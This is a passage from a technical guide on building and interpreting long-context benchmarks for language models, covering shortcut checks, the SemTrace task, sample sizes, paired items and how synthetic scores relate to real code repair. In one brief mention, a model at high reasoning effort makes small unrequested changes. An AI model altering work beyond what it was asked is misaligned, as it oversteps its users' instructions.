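| The full text with the evidence removed | Something in the remaining text gives the answer away | Chance |
| Nothing, because a simple script answers instead | A surface feature marks the answer | Chance |
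| A text with no fault in it | The model reports a fault whatever it reads | "No fault" |

### The question without its text

Models usually can't answer a generated question without its context, because the names and numbers are random. In *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed to answer questions about invented people when the biographies were left out.

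When a test uses real documents, models can answer far more of its questions without them. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, twelve models averaged 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. The paper concludes that the models rely mostly on the document, but they kept about two-fifths of their score without it. Other benchmarks discard questions that models can answer this way. *RECON* (2026), which tests memory in AI agents, gave three models 1,604 questions without the case file and dropped every question that at least two of them answered correctly, leaving 1,414. For *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about incident reports and little-known novels, and rejected 38% of the candidates because models could answer them without the document.

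This check can miss cases where a model recognises a text only once it sees it. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the expected value in tests from public Python projects and had models predict it from the project's code. They then used a tool to change each test's inputs and recompute the answer. All seven models did worse on the changed tests. GPT-4.1-Mini fell from 66.6% to 58.8% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69.1% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to memorisation, but the tool was also meant to make each test more complex, which may explain some of it.

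### The evidence alone

DeepSeek-R1 had the best score in that study, 69.1%, and it had received only the files that each test runs. Nearly a third of the problems were therefore too hard for it even without irrelevant code. A designer would learn little about the effect of length by adding 100,000 tokens to those problems.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines this check with the previous one in a formula:

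recovered share = (full text − no evidence) / (evidence alone − no evidence)

Suppose two models both score 60% on the full text and 90% on the evidence alone. One scores 10% with no evidence and the other 50%. The first recovers 50 of a possible 80 points, or 63%, and the second recovers 10 of 40, or 25%. Most of the second model's full-text score comes from something other than the text. The formula is meaningless when the evidence doesn't raise the score, and its result can exceed 100% when the surrounding text helps.

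### The text without the evidence

The deletion check on the crate puzzle proves that the answer no longer follows, but a model may still guess it. In the seven-line sample, deleting "Crate 9 is in the same room as crate 22" leaves crate 14 with no room. But crates 41 and 6 are already in the cold store, and the east loft holds only crate 22, so a model that expects every chain to end in a room will pick the loft and be right. Adding more rooms doesn't remove this cue. The generator has to leave some other chains without a room as well.

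Chen, Liu and colleagues checked every question by removing one clue at a time and rejecting the question if the remaining clues were still enough to answer it. After all their checks, 481 of 3,506 candidates remained. A designer who generates the text can fix the generator instead of discarding most of the questions.

Answer options can also contain cues that give away the correct answer. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which has multiple-choice questions about online discussions, tested for this by removing the four options and scoring free-text answers against the content of the correct one. It also shuffled the comments, and concluded that models could not solve the benchmark from such cues.

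### Scripts and keyword search

The parser that solves the syntax-bug task and the loop that solves the log task do the work those tasks are meant to test. This check should instead use scripts that are too crude to earn a good score by doing that work.

For the stock log, one such rule is "name the last shipment before the last delivery". On the twelve-line example, it gives the correct answer, line 10. This works because the generator added a delivery after the violation to keep the stocktake from going negative, and that delivery reveals where the violation is. Adding similar deliveries to stretches with no violation fixes this. For the bug task, a designer might try "name the only line with a `+ 1`" or "name the line whose spacing differs from its neighbours".

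Keyword search is worth running separately because it can beat far more elaborate methods. One task in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) gives a search system the trace of a failed program and requires it to find the relevant code. With only the top five results counted, keyword search scored 34% and the best system that compares texts by meaning scored 24%.

### Inputs with no fault, and chance levels

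A model that picks a random line in an 8,000-line file is right 0.0125% of the time. If it can narrow the search to 200 suspicious-looking lines, its chance rises to 0.5%. Accepting either neighbouring line as correct would triple both figures. With 100 items, blind guessing would get at least one right in only about 1% of runs.

Random guessing on a yes-or-no question ("Does this file contain a fault?") scores 50% on average if half the inputs are faulty, so a score of 58% on 100 items is weak evidence that a model does better than chance. If 90% of the inputs are faulty, a model that always answers yes scores 90%. The designer should therefore report both the share of faults found and the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged as faulty.

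False alarms matter more in practice than a balanced test suggests. Suppose a model finds 70% of faults and raises a false alarm on 20% of clean files. If one file in 50 is faulty, then 1,000 files yield 14 correct reports and 196 false ones, so about 7% of its reports are correct. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed their bug bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed bugs below 5%.

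The bug-free inputs should also contain edits, or a model can pass by noticing which files someone has edited. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses 332 sets of three functions, each with a correct function, a faulty variant and a rewrite that behaves like the original. A model that flags anything unusual will flag the rewrite too. The bug-free inputs should also include near misses, which look like bugs but aren't. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), a model checking that programs release memory after an error wrongly flagged an error path that ran before the program had reserved any.

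### Reproducing code and knowing what it does

A task can pass these checks even if a model solves it by recognising a familiar kind of code. To address this, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) separates **lexical recall**, which is reproducing code from the input word for word, from **semantic recall**, which is remembering what the code does. For a function that sorts a list, lexical recall means copying the function out, and semantic recall means using it to work out the list it returns. A model can often predict a sorted list without reading the function closely, because it has seen thousands of sorting functions.

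They tested ten models, of which GPT-4.1 was the strongest. Each input was about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long and contained one target function, placed at one of 11 positions among 20, 40, 60 or 80 unrelated Python functions. For lexical recall, every line began with a random key, and the model had to copy out the function between two given keys. For semantic recall, they used CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions for which the model predicts the output from an input, or finds an input that gives a stated output. The prompts ended with the opening of the answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

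### The line-removal measure

To find out how much CRUXEval depends on reading the code, Štorek and colleagues deleted lines from its functions in every possible combination, which gave 71,994 incomplete functions. They define a task's sensitivity for a function C as

Sens(C) = average over the incomplete versions of [R(C) − R(C′)] / [R(C) + ε]

where R(C) is the model's accuracy on the complete function, R(C′) its accuracy on an incomplete version, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model scores 80% on the complete function and averages 20% on the incomplete ones, the sensitivity is 0.75. A value near 1 means the model needs the missing lines.

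The Python interpreter serves as the baseline because it can't guess what a function is meant to do. Its accuracy fell exponentially as lines were removed, while the models' accuracy fell far more gradually. With half the lines gone, the models lost 44.15% of their accuracy at finding inputs and 59.74% at predicting outputs, so they kept about two-fifths of their output accuracy on code that mostly could not run. Štorek and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of familiar patterns. The models may also have remembered some answers, because CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and the measure can't distinguish a remembered answer from a good guess.

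### SemTrace

SemTrace is their replacement, a task in which a guess is worthless. The following function has the same form as theirs, with different numbers:

```
def fill(n):
    out = [0] * 4
    out[2] = n + 31
    out[0] = n - 57
    out[3] = n - 19
    out[1] = n + 94
    return out
```

For n = 46, the model must answer `[-11, 140, 77, 27]`. The generator draws each number at random from −100 to 99, shuffles the lines and writes between four and ten of them. A guess at one line has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, so a guess at a whole list has at most a (1/200)⁴ chance, or 6.25 in ten billion. Unlike in CogniLoad, the lines are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the others, and the designer can count how many the model got right.

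The table shows accuracy for the six larger models when the target function stood alone.

| Model | CRUXEval, predicting outputs | SemTrace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 | 54% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 62% | 85% |
| Codestral 22B | 50% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 12% |

The top four models did better on SemTrace than on CRUXEval when the target function appeared alone, but not when other functions surrounded it. As the target moved toward the middle of the input, median accuracy fell by up to 92.73% on SemTrace and by 53.36% on CRUXEval. The larger models could still copy out the function with over 95% accuracy wherever it appeared. Results were similar in JavaScript and PHP, with median drops of about 80% and 76% on SemTrace, though several models failed the PHP version at every position.

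These percentages are relative to each model's best score at the same length. With 80 other functions, for example, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B fell from a best score of about 58% to about 5%, a loss of 53 percentage points, or 91.38%. That percentage doesn't include the roughly 27 points the model lost even at its best position compared with the function alone.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the models that copied whole functions well struggled to retrieve a single line by its key. SemTrace uses single lines in shuffled order, so some of its errors may be failures to find the right line. This also makes the contrast with copying harder to interpret.

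GPT-4.1 was the exception, staying near 100% at every position. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised sums of two-digit numbers, so they gave it longer ones. Three digits made no difference, but with four its accuracy dropped by up to 31 points in the middle, and with six it lost up to 43% of its best score. Memorisation would explain this. But only the sums got harder, while the function's structure and the number of lines to recall stayed the same, so the size of a SemTrace drop depends on a model's arithmetic as well as its recall. Anyone using the task on a newer model should use the longest numbers the model can still handle when given the function alone.

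### Evidence from 2026 models

No one appears to have published a rerun of SemTrace on 2026 models, although Štorek and colleagues published the final version of the SemTrace paper in July 2026. The closest test is in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses school arithmetic. They put one problem at the end or in the middle of the input and filled the rest with other problems, either unanswered or with worked solutions. Each figure below comes from 50 problems.

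| Model | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 94% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% | 68% |

Worked solutions did not hurt three of the four models, even at eight times the length. They should have if the models understood text in the middle badly. More likely, the unanswered problems confused the models about which problem to solve. Among five older models in the same study, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched something in the surrounding text, compared with 22% at the end. The harm from unanswered problems is therefore mostly an effect of distractors, and only weak support for SemTrace's finding.

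The ban on written reasoning probably matters more than the models' age. A model allowed to write out its reasoning will copy the assignment lines before doing the sums, which turns semantic recall into lexical recall. Despite the ban, the Gemma and Llama models sometimes left sums unfinished, writing `81-43` instead of 38, and the scoring accepted it. They did this more often when the function was near the middle. Du and colleagues got a similar gain by having a model copy the evidence into a fresh prompt. But Jain and Velingker found that the benefit of reasoning on their long word lists differed sharply between 2026 models, so a designer should run SemTrace with reasoning on and off.

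### Do programmers need this?

Hardly any programmers fill a list with arbitrary sums and then work out the result by hand; they run the code instead. Real code is also far more predictable than SemTrace, and a reader who uses that predictability is reading well. On this view, SemTrace penalises models for lacking a skill that nobody needs.

Štorek and colleagues reply that the randomness lets them trace an error to a line the model failed to recall, and that tests with familiar code overestimate how well models handle unfamiliar code. They also say that legal work makes the same demand, since a reader has to find rules of the form "if A, then check B and C" in a long document and apply them exactly. Wang and colleagues add that developers do trace execution in their heads across several files when they debug.

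The reply is right about bugs. The faulty line in the shop example, `sales[first:last]`, is how a programmer would normally write that slice, so a model that relies on what such code usually does will miss the bug. Business code also contains many constants that no one could guess, such as the order value above which delivery is free.

The sums are harder to defend because they add a difficulty that most debugging lacks. A designer could keep the unpredictability and drop the arithmetic by generating a price list with arbitrary thresholds for each type of customer and asking which rule applies to one order. Each line would still be independent and random, but guesses would be right much more often than in SemTrace. With five possible rules, a guess would be right 20% of the time, so the designer would have to ask about several orders at once.

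## Running the experiment and reading the scores

A task that passes these checks can still give misleading results if the designer runs too few items or compares scores from runs with different settings.

### How many items each setting needs

A score on n items estimates the score the model would get on an endless supply of items from the same generator. The 95% interval extends in each direction by about

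1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction. For 25 items and a score of 50%, this comes to 0.196, or about 20 points either way. The table gives the margin in points for three sample sizes.

| Items per setting | Score near 50% | Score near 90% | Gap between two settings, both near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 | ±12 | ±28 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±6 | ±14 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±3 | ±7 |

The last column matters most because designers usually want to know whether one setting is harder than another, and both scores are uncertain. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model answers all 25 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the model's true accuracy could be as low as about 88%. With 100 correct answers out of 100, it could be as low as about 97%.

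*Bug In the Code Stack* describes 25 runs per length. With that many runs, GPT-4o's score falls by 8 ± 23 points between 500 and 16,000 tokens, so the true change may be zero. Claude 3 Opus's score falls by 66 ± 21 points, which chance can't explain.

But the published scores aren't all multiples of 4%, which they would be if each came from 25 single answers. Including one bug of each of the seven types in every run doesn't fit the scores either, because a model's average over types would then match its average over lengths. These averages are 80.1% and 81.3% for GPT-4o, and 69.1% and 71.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rounding can't explain differences that large. So the types probably didn't appear equally often, and it's unclear how many runs each score is based on.

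Adding new items reduces the standard error more than repeating the same ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 700 trials on a set of scientific computing tasks, ten for each of 70 tasks. With 700 separate tasks the standard error would be about 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. The model solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never, so repeat runs added little information, and the 700 trials were about as informative as 120 to 200 separate tasks. Since a generator can produce as many new items as needed, it is normally better to run 400 items once than 40 items ten times.

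### The same item at every length

*Bug In the Code Stack* drew the type of each bug at random. GPT-4o got 18% of missing quotation marks right and about 90% of the other bugs. If 25 items at one length happened to include one missing quotation mark and 25 at another length included six, the second score would be about 15 points lower for that reason alone.

Paired items prevent this. The generator writes the evidence, the question and the answer once, then surrounds them with different amounts of filler, so the model faces the same core problem at every length. Suppose a model answers 100 such items at two lengths, with these invented results:

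| | Right at 128,000 tokens | Wrong at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at 8,000 tokens** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong at 8,000 tokens** | 2 | 18 |

The model scores 80% on the short versions of the 100 items and 70% on the long ones. The result was the same at both lengths for 86 items. Of the other 14, 12 went from right to wrong in the long version and 2 went from wrong to right. If length made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The interval for the gap is 10 points, give or take 7. If the short and long items were unrelated sets, it would be 10 points, give or take 12, and the gap could be due to chance. Unrelated sets would need about 280 items at each length to give an interval as narrow as the paired one.

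The gain depends on the model being consistent. If 25 items had gone from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the gap would still be 10 points, but the margin would again be 12 points.

Some of the model's 80 successes were lucky and would not repeat, so the designer should not conclude from the table that length made the model fail 12 items it could solve. The 78% loss that Haroon and colleagues reported has the same flaw. The 10-point gap doesn't have this bias, because luck also turns wrong answers into right ones. Running the short versions twice shows how many answers change by chance.

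### Where the evidence sits

If a generator lengthens an input by adding all the filler after the evidence, the evidence stays at the very top. In Kamradt's test, GPT-4 found a needle there at every length, so a test built this way would have shown no effect of length. Adding all the filler before the evidence causes the opposite problem, because the evidence is then always next to the question.

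*Bug In the Code Stack* tested every evidence depth at every input length. This design can show, for instance, that a model misses evidence only when it is in the middle of a long input, but it needs many items. With five runs for each combination of depth and length, a score of 50% has a margin of error of 44 points either way. Averaging over all six lengths gives each depth only 30 runs and a margin of 18 points, so the dip the paper reports near the middle is uncertain for any one model.

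If position isn't the subject of the experiment, the designer can randomise it. The generator draws a relative position for each item, such as 37% of the way down, and uses it at every length, so the items stay paired across lengths. Placing 20 of every 100 items in each fifth of the input keeps the random positions from clustering in one part of it.

### Settings to fix and report

**Reasoning effort** is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Higher settings don't always improve scores. On FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. According to Anthropic, at higher settings it more often made small, unrequested changes, which the grader counts as failures.

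OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's best score across effort levels, which tends to overstate a model's performance. Suppose a model's true score is 80% at each of four effort levels, and a tester runs a separate set of 100 items at each. On average, the best of the four scores will be about 84%.

**The output limit** should be large enough for the model's reply to the longest input, since many of the failures in CogniLoad were replies cut off at the limit.

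**Tools** include code execution and the software around the model. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's default software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which kept the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

**Prompt order** means whether the question comes before the text, after it or both. If the question comes only at the end, the model can't use it while processing the text. *Bug In the Code Stack* put the task and two worked examples first, then the code, then the list of bug types and the answer format.

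**Sampling** covers the temperature and the number of runs per item. Anthropic's standard configuration uses maximum effort and default sampling settings, and averages scores over five trials.

Testers now also have to report which model answered. Claude Fable 5's safeguards could pass a request to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who couldn't easily tell when this had happened. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes the effort level and the fallback setting in the model's label.

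### Sorting the failures

After the runs, the designer can sort the wrong answers into five kinds by working through the table in order. The order matters because a reply that ran out of tokens will usually also lack an answer in the right format.

| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Out of budget | The reply stopped at the token limit. A rerun with twice the limit shows whether the model would have got there. |
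| Refusal to answer | The model or its provider declined the request. If the same puzzle with different nouns gets an answer, the subject caused the refusal. |
| Wrong format | A person or a more lenient program finds the right answer in the reply. |
| Evidence not found | The model can't recite the evidence when asked for it word for word. |
| Found but misused | The model recites the evidence correctly but still gives a wrong answer. |

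A reply such as "the text contains no such crate" is a false claim about the text, not a refusal, so it counts as "evidence not found" unless the recitation check shows that the model found the evidence.

*Bug In the Code Stack* shows why this sorting matters. It counted an answer as a failure if either the line number or the bug type was wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% of mismatched quotation marks right but only 5% of missing ones. A model that detects `"hello'` would probably also detect `"hello`, so it probably often found the right line but chose the wrong label, especially since the prompt's only quotation example was labeled "mismatched". Scoring the line and the type separately would have shown whether this happened.

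In the paired example, suppose that of the 12 items the model lost at 128,000 tokens, it ran out of output budget on 7, refused 1, answered 1 in the wrong format, failed to find the evidence for 2 and misused the evidence on 1. The output limit would then account for more of the decline than failures to find or use the evidence.

### Measuring the loss relative to short-text ability

Models differ on short inputs too, so a high average over many lengths may show only that a model is good at the task. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, proposed a metric, LongScore, to separate the two. They define a model's base ability as its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and then calculate

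LongScore = (score at the longer length − base ability) / base ability

A LongScore of −20% means that the model scored a fifth lower on long texts than on short ones. The benchmark that uses this metric has eight tasks, such as answering questions about an article, with 100 samples per task at each length. It lengthens each input by adding other articles of a similar kind, and it leaves out questions that models can answer without the text.

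The table gives their results for four models, averaged over all the tasks and over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average score | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The models rank in the same order by average score as by base ability, but Llama 3.1 8B moves from third to first when ranked by LongScore. It kept more of its ability, although the larger Qwen model still scored higher on average. LongScore is therefore more useful for comparing methods of extending a model's context than for choosing a model for a task.

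Yang and colleagues also argue that LongScore distinguishes between models better than raw scores do. Their evidence includes the average scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash on an older benchmark, 57.8 and 56.0, which become LongScores of −2.9% and −6.0%. The gap grows from 1.8 to 3.1 points, but almost all of that growth comes from dividing by a base of about 0.6. The division enlarges the random error by the same factor, so the difference is no easier to detect.

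LongScore becomes unstable when base ability is low, as its developers acknowledge. It also doesn't correct for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that falls from 40% to 25% has dropped to chance, yet its LongScore is only −37.5%. Subtracting the chance score from both figures first gives −100%. Because the added articles are distractors, LongScore on this benchmark measures the combined effect of length and distractors.

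### Ceilings and floors

Two models that both score 100% may differ greatly in ability if the items are too easy to show the difference. This is a **ceiling effect**. In a **floor effect**, the items are so hard that every model scores near chance and can't drop much lower. Either effect can make a model look unaffected by length.

The designer of a generated task can run a small pilot and change the settings if the items are too easy or too hard, whereas a tester using a fixed benchmark can do little about this. If the strongest model solves every long item, the designer can add distractors or reasoning steps. If the weakest model fails even the short items, the designer should generate easier ones or leave that model out of the comparison.

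### What still separates frontier models

MRCR asks a model to return one particular reply among many to similar requests, and until recently it separated models well. With eight such requests in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.9%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored close to the maximum.

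GraphWalks is harder to saturate. Its input lists the links of a large network. In one version the model names every node that links directly to a given node, and in the other it searches outward from a starting node, step by step. The scores combine how many of the right nodes the model names with how few wrong ones it adds. Agentpedia gives results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.

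| Test | Input length | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | 256,000–512,000 tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol: 91.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100.0% |
| MRCR, eight requests | 512,000–1 million tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, outward search | 256,000 tokens | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.9 | Claude Mythos 5: 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, outward search | 1 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.8: 68.1 | Claude Mythos 5: 79.4 |

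Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the direct-link version at a million tokens and 18 points lower when it had to search outward at the same length. The dependent steps therefore seem to separate models' scores more than length does.

Frontier models now have almost no synthetic long-context tests in common. OpenAI's table leaves the MRCR cells for Claude and Gemini blank. ProgramBench is the only test in the long-context sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its September card for Fable 5.1. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. The work can fill a million-token window, but nobody controls the context length, so a failure can't be traced to it. Anthropic's own models also score close together on ProgramBench, with 87.6% for Fable 5.1, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5.

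The index Artificial Analysis used for Claude Fable 5.2 in November has nine evaluations, and none is a synthetic long-context test. Opper, which sells access to many models, lists GPT-6 Astra at 81% for "long-context reasoning" but doesn't name the test.

Tests that require many dependent steps or a check of the whole input are the most likely to separate today's models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored far lower on Yen and colleagues' state-tracking tasks than on recall. GPT-6 Astra's gains on MRCR are in recall and don't show how much it has improved at tracking changes.

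## Judging what the results say about failures in real work

A team that wants a model to review its codebase might draw any of three conclusions about its own work from a score such as GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on MRCR. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model with the higher synthetic score will do better at real work. | Scores for many models on both kinds of test, plus a short test to allow for general ability |
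| Real work will start to fail at the length where the synthetic score drops. | The same real tasks at several lengths, with repeated runs |
| Real failures have the same cause as the synthetic ones. | An experiment that changes only the suspected cause in a real task |

### Ranking models

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task, most of them realistic, such as answering questions about novels, summarising legal cases and citing sources for an answer. They concluded that needle tests don't reliably predict performance on the realistic tasks. Most of the models had perfect needle scores, so the needle tests couldn't distinguish between them.

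*CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of encoding word positions, reports near-perfect accuracy for every method on two RULER needle tasks at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, although the methods differed clearly on realistic tasks. On another synthetic task, looking up numbers, every method scored about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

Harder synthetic tests can do better. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* reports results for LongBioBench, which hides its evidence among biographies of the same form. Across the 12 models that took both tests at 128,000 tokens, LongBioBench scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation with RULER, another synthetic test, was only 0.559.

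With only twelve models, the true correlation with HELMET could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.96. HELMET also contains some synthetic recall tasks, which would raise the correlation if they counted toward the score. The LongBioBench paper acknowledges that the benchmark is not a perfect proxy for real tasks.

Cao, Zou and Wang (2025), in *SYNC*, found weaker correlations. The models they tested read a list of one-way links between numbered nodes, spread through filler text, and then answered three increasingly difficult questions about the same text: which nodes a given node links to, what the shortest path between two nodes is, and what the longest path in the network is. A second set of tasks used dictionaries between invented languages. Cao and colleagues ranked 14 models on each task at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and compared these rankings with those on realistic tasks such as document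 questions, summaries and questions about code. They left out the hardest synthetic tasks, which most models failed.

| Task | Average rank correlation with the realistic tasks |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.57 |
| Directly linked nodes | 0.56 |
| Translation with one dictionary | 0.56 |
| Translation through several dictionaries | 0.52 |
| RULER's needle test with several values | 0.56 |
| Looking up a key in a data file | 0.48 |
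| The realistic tasks themselves | 0.51 |

Cao and colleagues note that the shortest path task did best, and suggest that real tasks may depend on keeping track of intermediate results. But it beat the needle test by only 0.01, and with 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.57 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.85.

The last row is more informative because it shows that the realistic tasks agreed with one another no better than they agreed with the synthetic tasks. HELMET's categories also correlated weakly with each other. So there is no single "real" ranking for a synthetic test to reproduce, and a model that is best at summaries may not be best at code. Cao and colleagues warn against choosing a model for real use on SYNC scores alone.

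LongBioBench's higher figure doesn't necessarily make it the better test. Its designers compared one overall score with another, and averaging scores over many tasks removes much of the noise. Cao and colleagues instead averaged correlations with individual tasks, each of which is still affected by that noise.

### General ability

Two unrelated tests can agree just because some models are better than others at nearly everything. For example, in *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) took 19 cheap benchmarks, including exam questions, logic puzzles and short programming problems, and looked for a small set of items that would predict how 14 models score as agents on four expensive benchmarks, which test skills such as fixing bugs in real software. With a few hundred items or fewer, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.80, and the method picked the better of two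 models about 85% of the time.

Song and colleagues classify only two of the 19 benchmarks as requiring a model to combine information from a long context. They chose the items that predicted the agent scores, so an arbitrary short test would predict those scores less well. Still, a correlation of about 0.85 between a long synthetic test and a set of real tasks is not by itself evidence that the two have anything related to length in common.

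The standard way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree among models of equal general ability. If x is the synthetic score, y the real score and z a score on short tasks, it is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where r_xy is the correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with z. The partial correlation is then (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. Most of the impressive 0.85 would have come from general ability.

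LongBioBench's designers didn't make this adjustment, but their test is less prone to the problem than most. Almost every model scored nearly 100% on almost all its tasks at 2,000 tokens, so the differences at 128,000 tokens must come mainly from the added text. HELMET's scores have no such baseline. A stronger comparison would correlate each model's drop in score from short to long inputs on the synthetic test with its drop on real tasks.

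How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. A team that only wants to pick the better of two models can use the ranking regardless of what produced it, though a cheaper short test might have worked just as well. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved the use of long inputs has to account for general ability.

### The length at which real work fails

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen level of reliability on a defined workload. A model's effective length therefore depends on the workload and the reliability the team needs. The book recommends measuring it with tasks paired across context sizes, like the paired items of a generated test, and running each several times.

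*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) has the best-known results on how models' performance on real code changes with prompt length. In one part, the model gets a bug report from GitHub and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. The prompt contains the files that the real fix changed, padded to the target length with random files from the same project. In the other part, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a project's code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models, both now obsolete.

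| Task and model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Fixing bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 70 | 72 | 67 | – | – |
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 71 | 72 | 68 | 68 | 70 |

Claude's often-quoted fall from 29% to 3% on bug fixing overstates the effect of long inputs. Anthropic sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a 200,000-token window, although Rando and colleagues list it at 256,000. The bug-fixing inputs at 256K held 62 files of about 4,200 tokens on average, or roughly 260,000 tokens, so many of them may not have fitted. The question inputs at 256K were only about 170,000 tokens long, and Claude did as well on them as it had at shorter lengths. The fall from 29% to 15% by 128K avoids this problem, but with 100 bugs at each length, that 14-point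 drop has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The bugs also weren't the same at every length. Those at 32K tokens came from 12 projects and those at a million came from seven, so the longer inputs may contain harder bugs. Gemini's flat scores up to 256K suggest that difficulty didn't change much over that range. The drop in its scores after that could come from the added length or from the change in projects.

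The table does show that the same model can get worse on one task and not on another over the same range of lengths. A synthetic curve could match at most one of them. Even on the same kind of task, a model's results at shorter lengths can be a poor guide to its results at longer ones. Qwen2.5-14B answered between 62% and 70% of the questions correctly at every length up to 512K tokens, but only 40% at a million. Rando and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer performance at long lengths from performance at short ones.

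Real text also differs from filler in that it can help. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, had GPT-5-mini fix 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests. They tried 61 combinations of files, functions and line numbers in the prompt, with one attempt per bug. The table shows the four combinations that varied only the files.

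| Files in the prompt | Average tokens | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the bug report | – | 3.6% |
| The files that the real fix changed | 12,000 | 56.2% |
| Those, plus files linked to them by imports | 96,000 | 59.4% |
| Those, plus files that a model judged relevant | 58,000 | 60.6% |

Including eight times as much code did not hurt performance and may have helped slightly. The differences among the last three rows are small, but they recur when the other settings change. With the same functions and line numbers, adding imported files helped in 14 of 20 comparisons, and adding files that a model chose helped in 19 of 20. These comparisons reuse the same 500 bugs, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate experiments.

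The model that chose the extra files was also given the correct location of each bug, which no one has in practice, so the 60.6% is probably optimistic. Still, it is plausible that extra files help, because a file that uses the faulty function may explain what the function should do. In a controlled task, the designer makes sure that added text can't change or support the answer, so a longer input can only hurt or make no difference. On a real project, the team has to weigh a possible loss from length against the value of the extra information, and a synthetic curve estimates only the loss.

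When the prompt included the imported files, using extra line numbers to mark the faulty lines and ten lines on either side of them reduced the number of fixed bugs from 297 to 276. Prompt length can't explain the drop, because the model already had the whole files. The less precise markings may have drawn the model's attention to the wrong code, but the drop was smaller or absent in other settings.

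### Finding the cause

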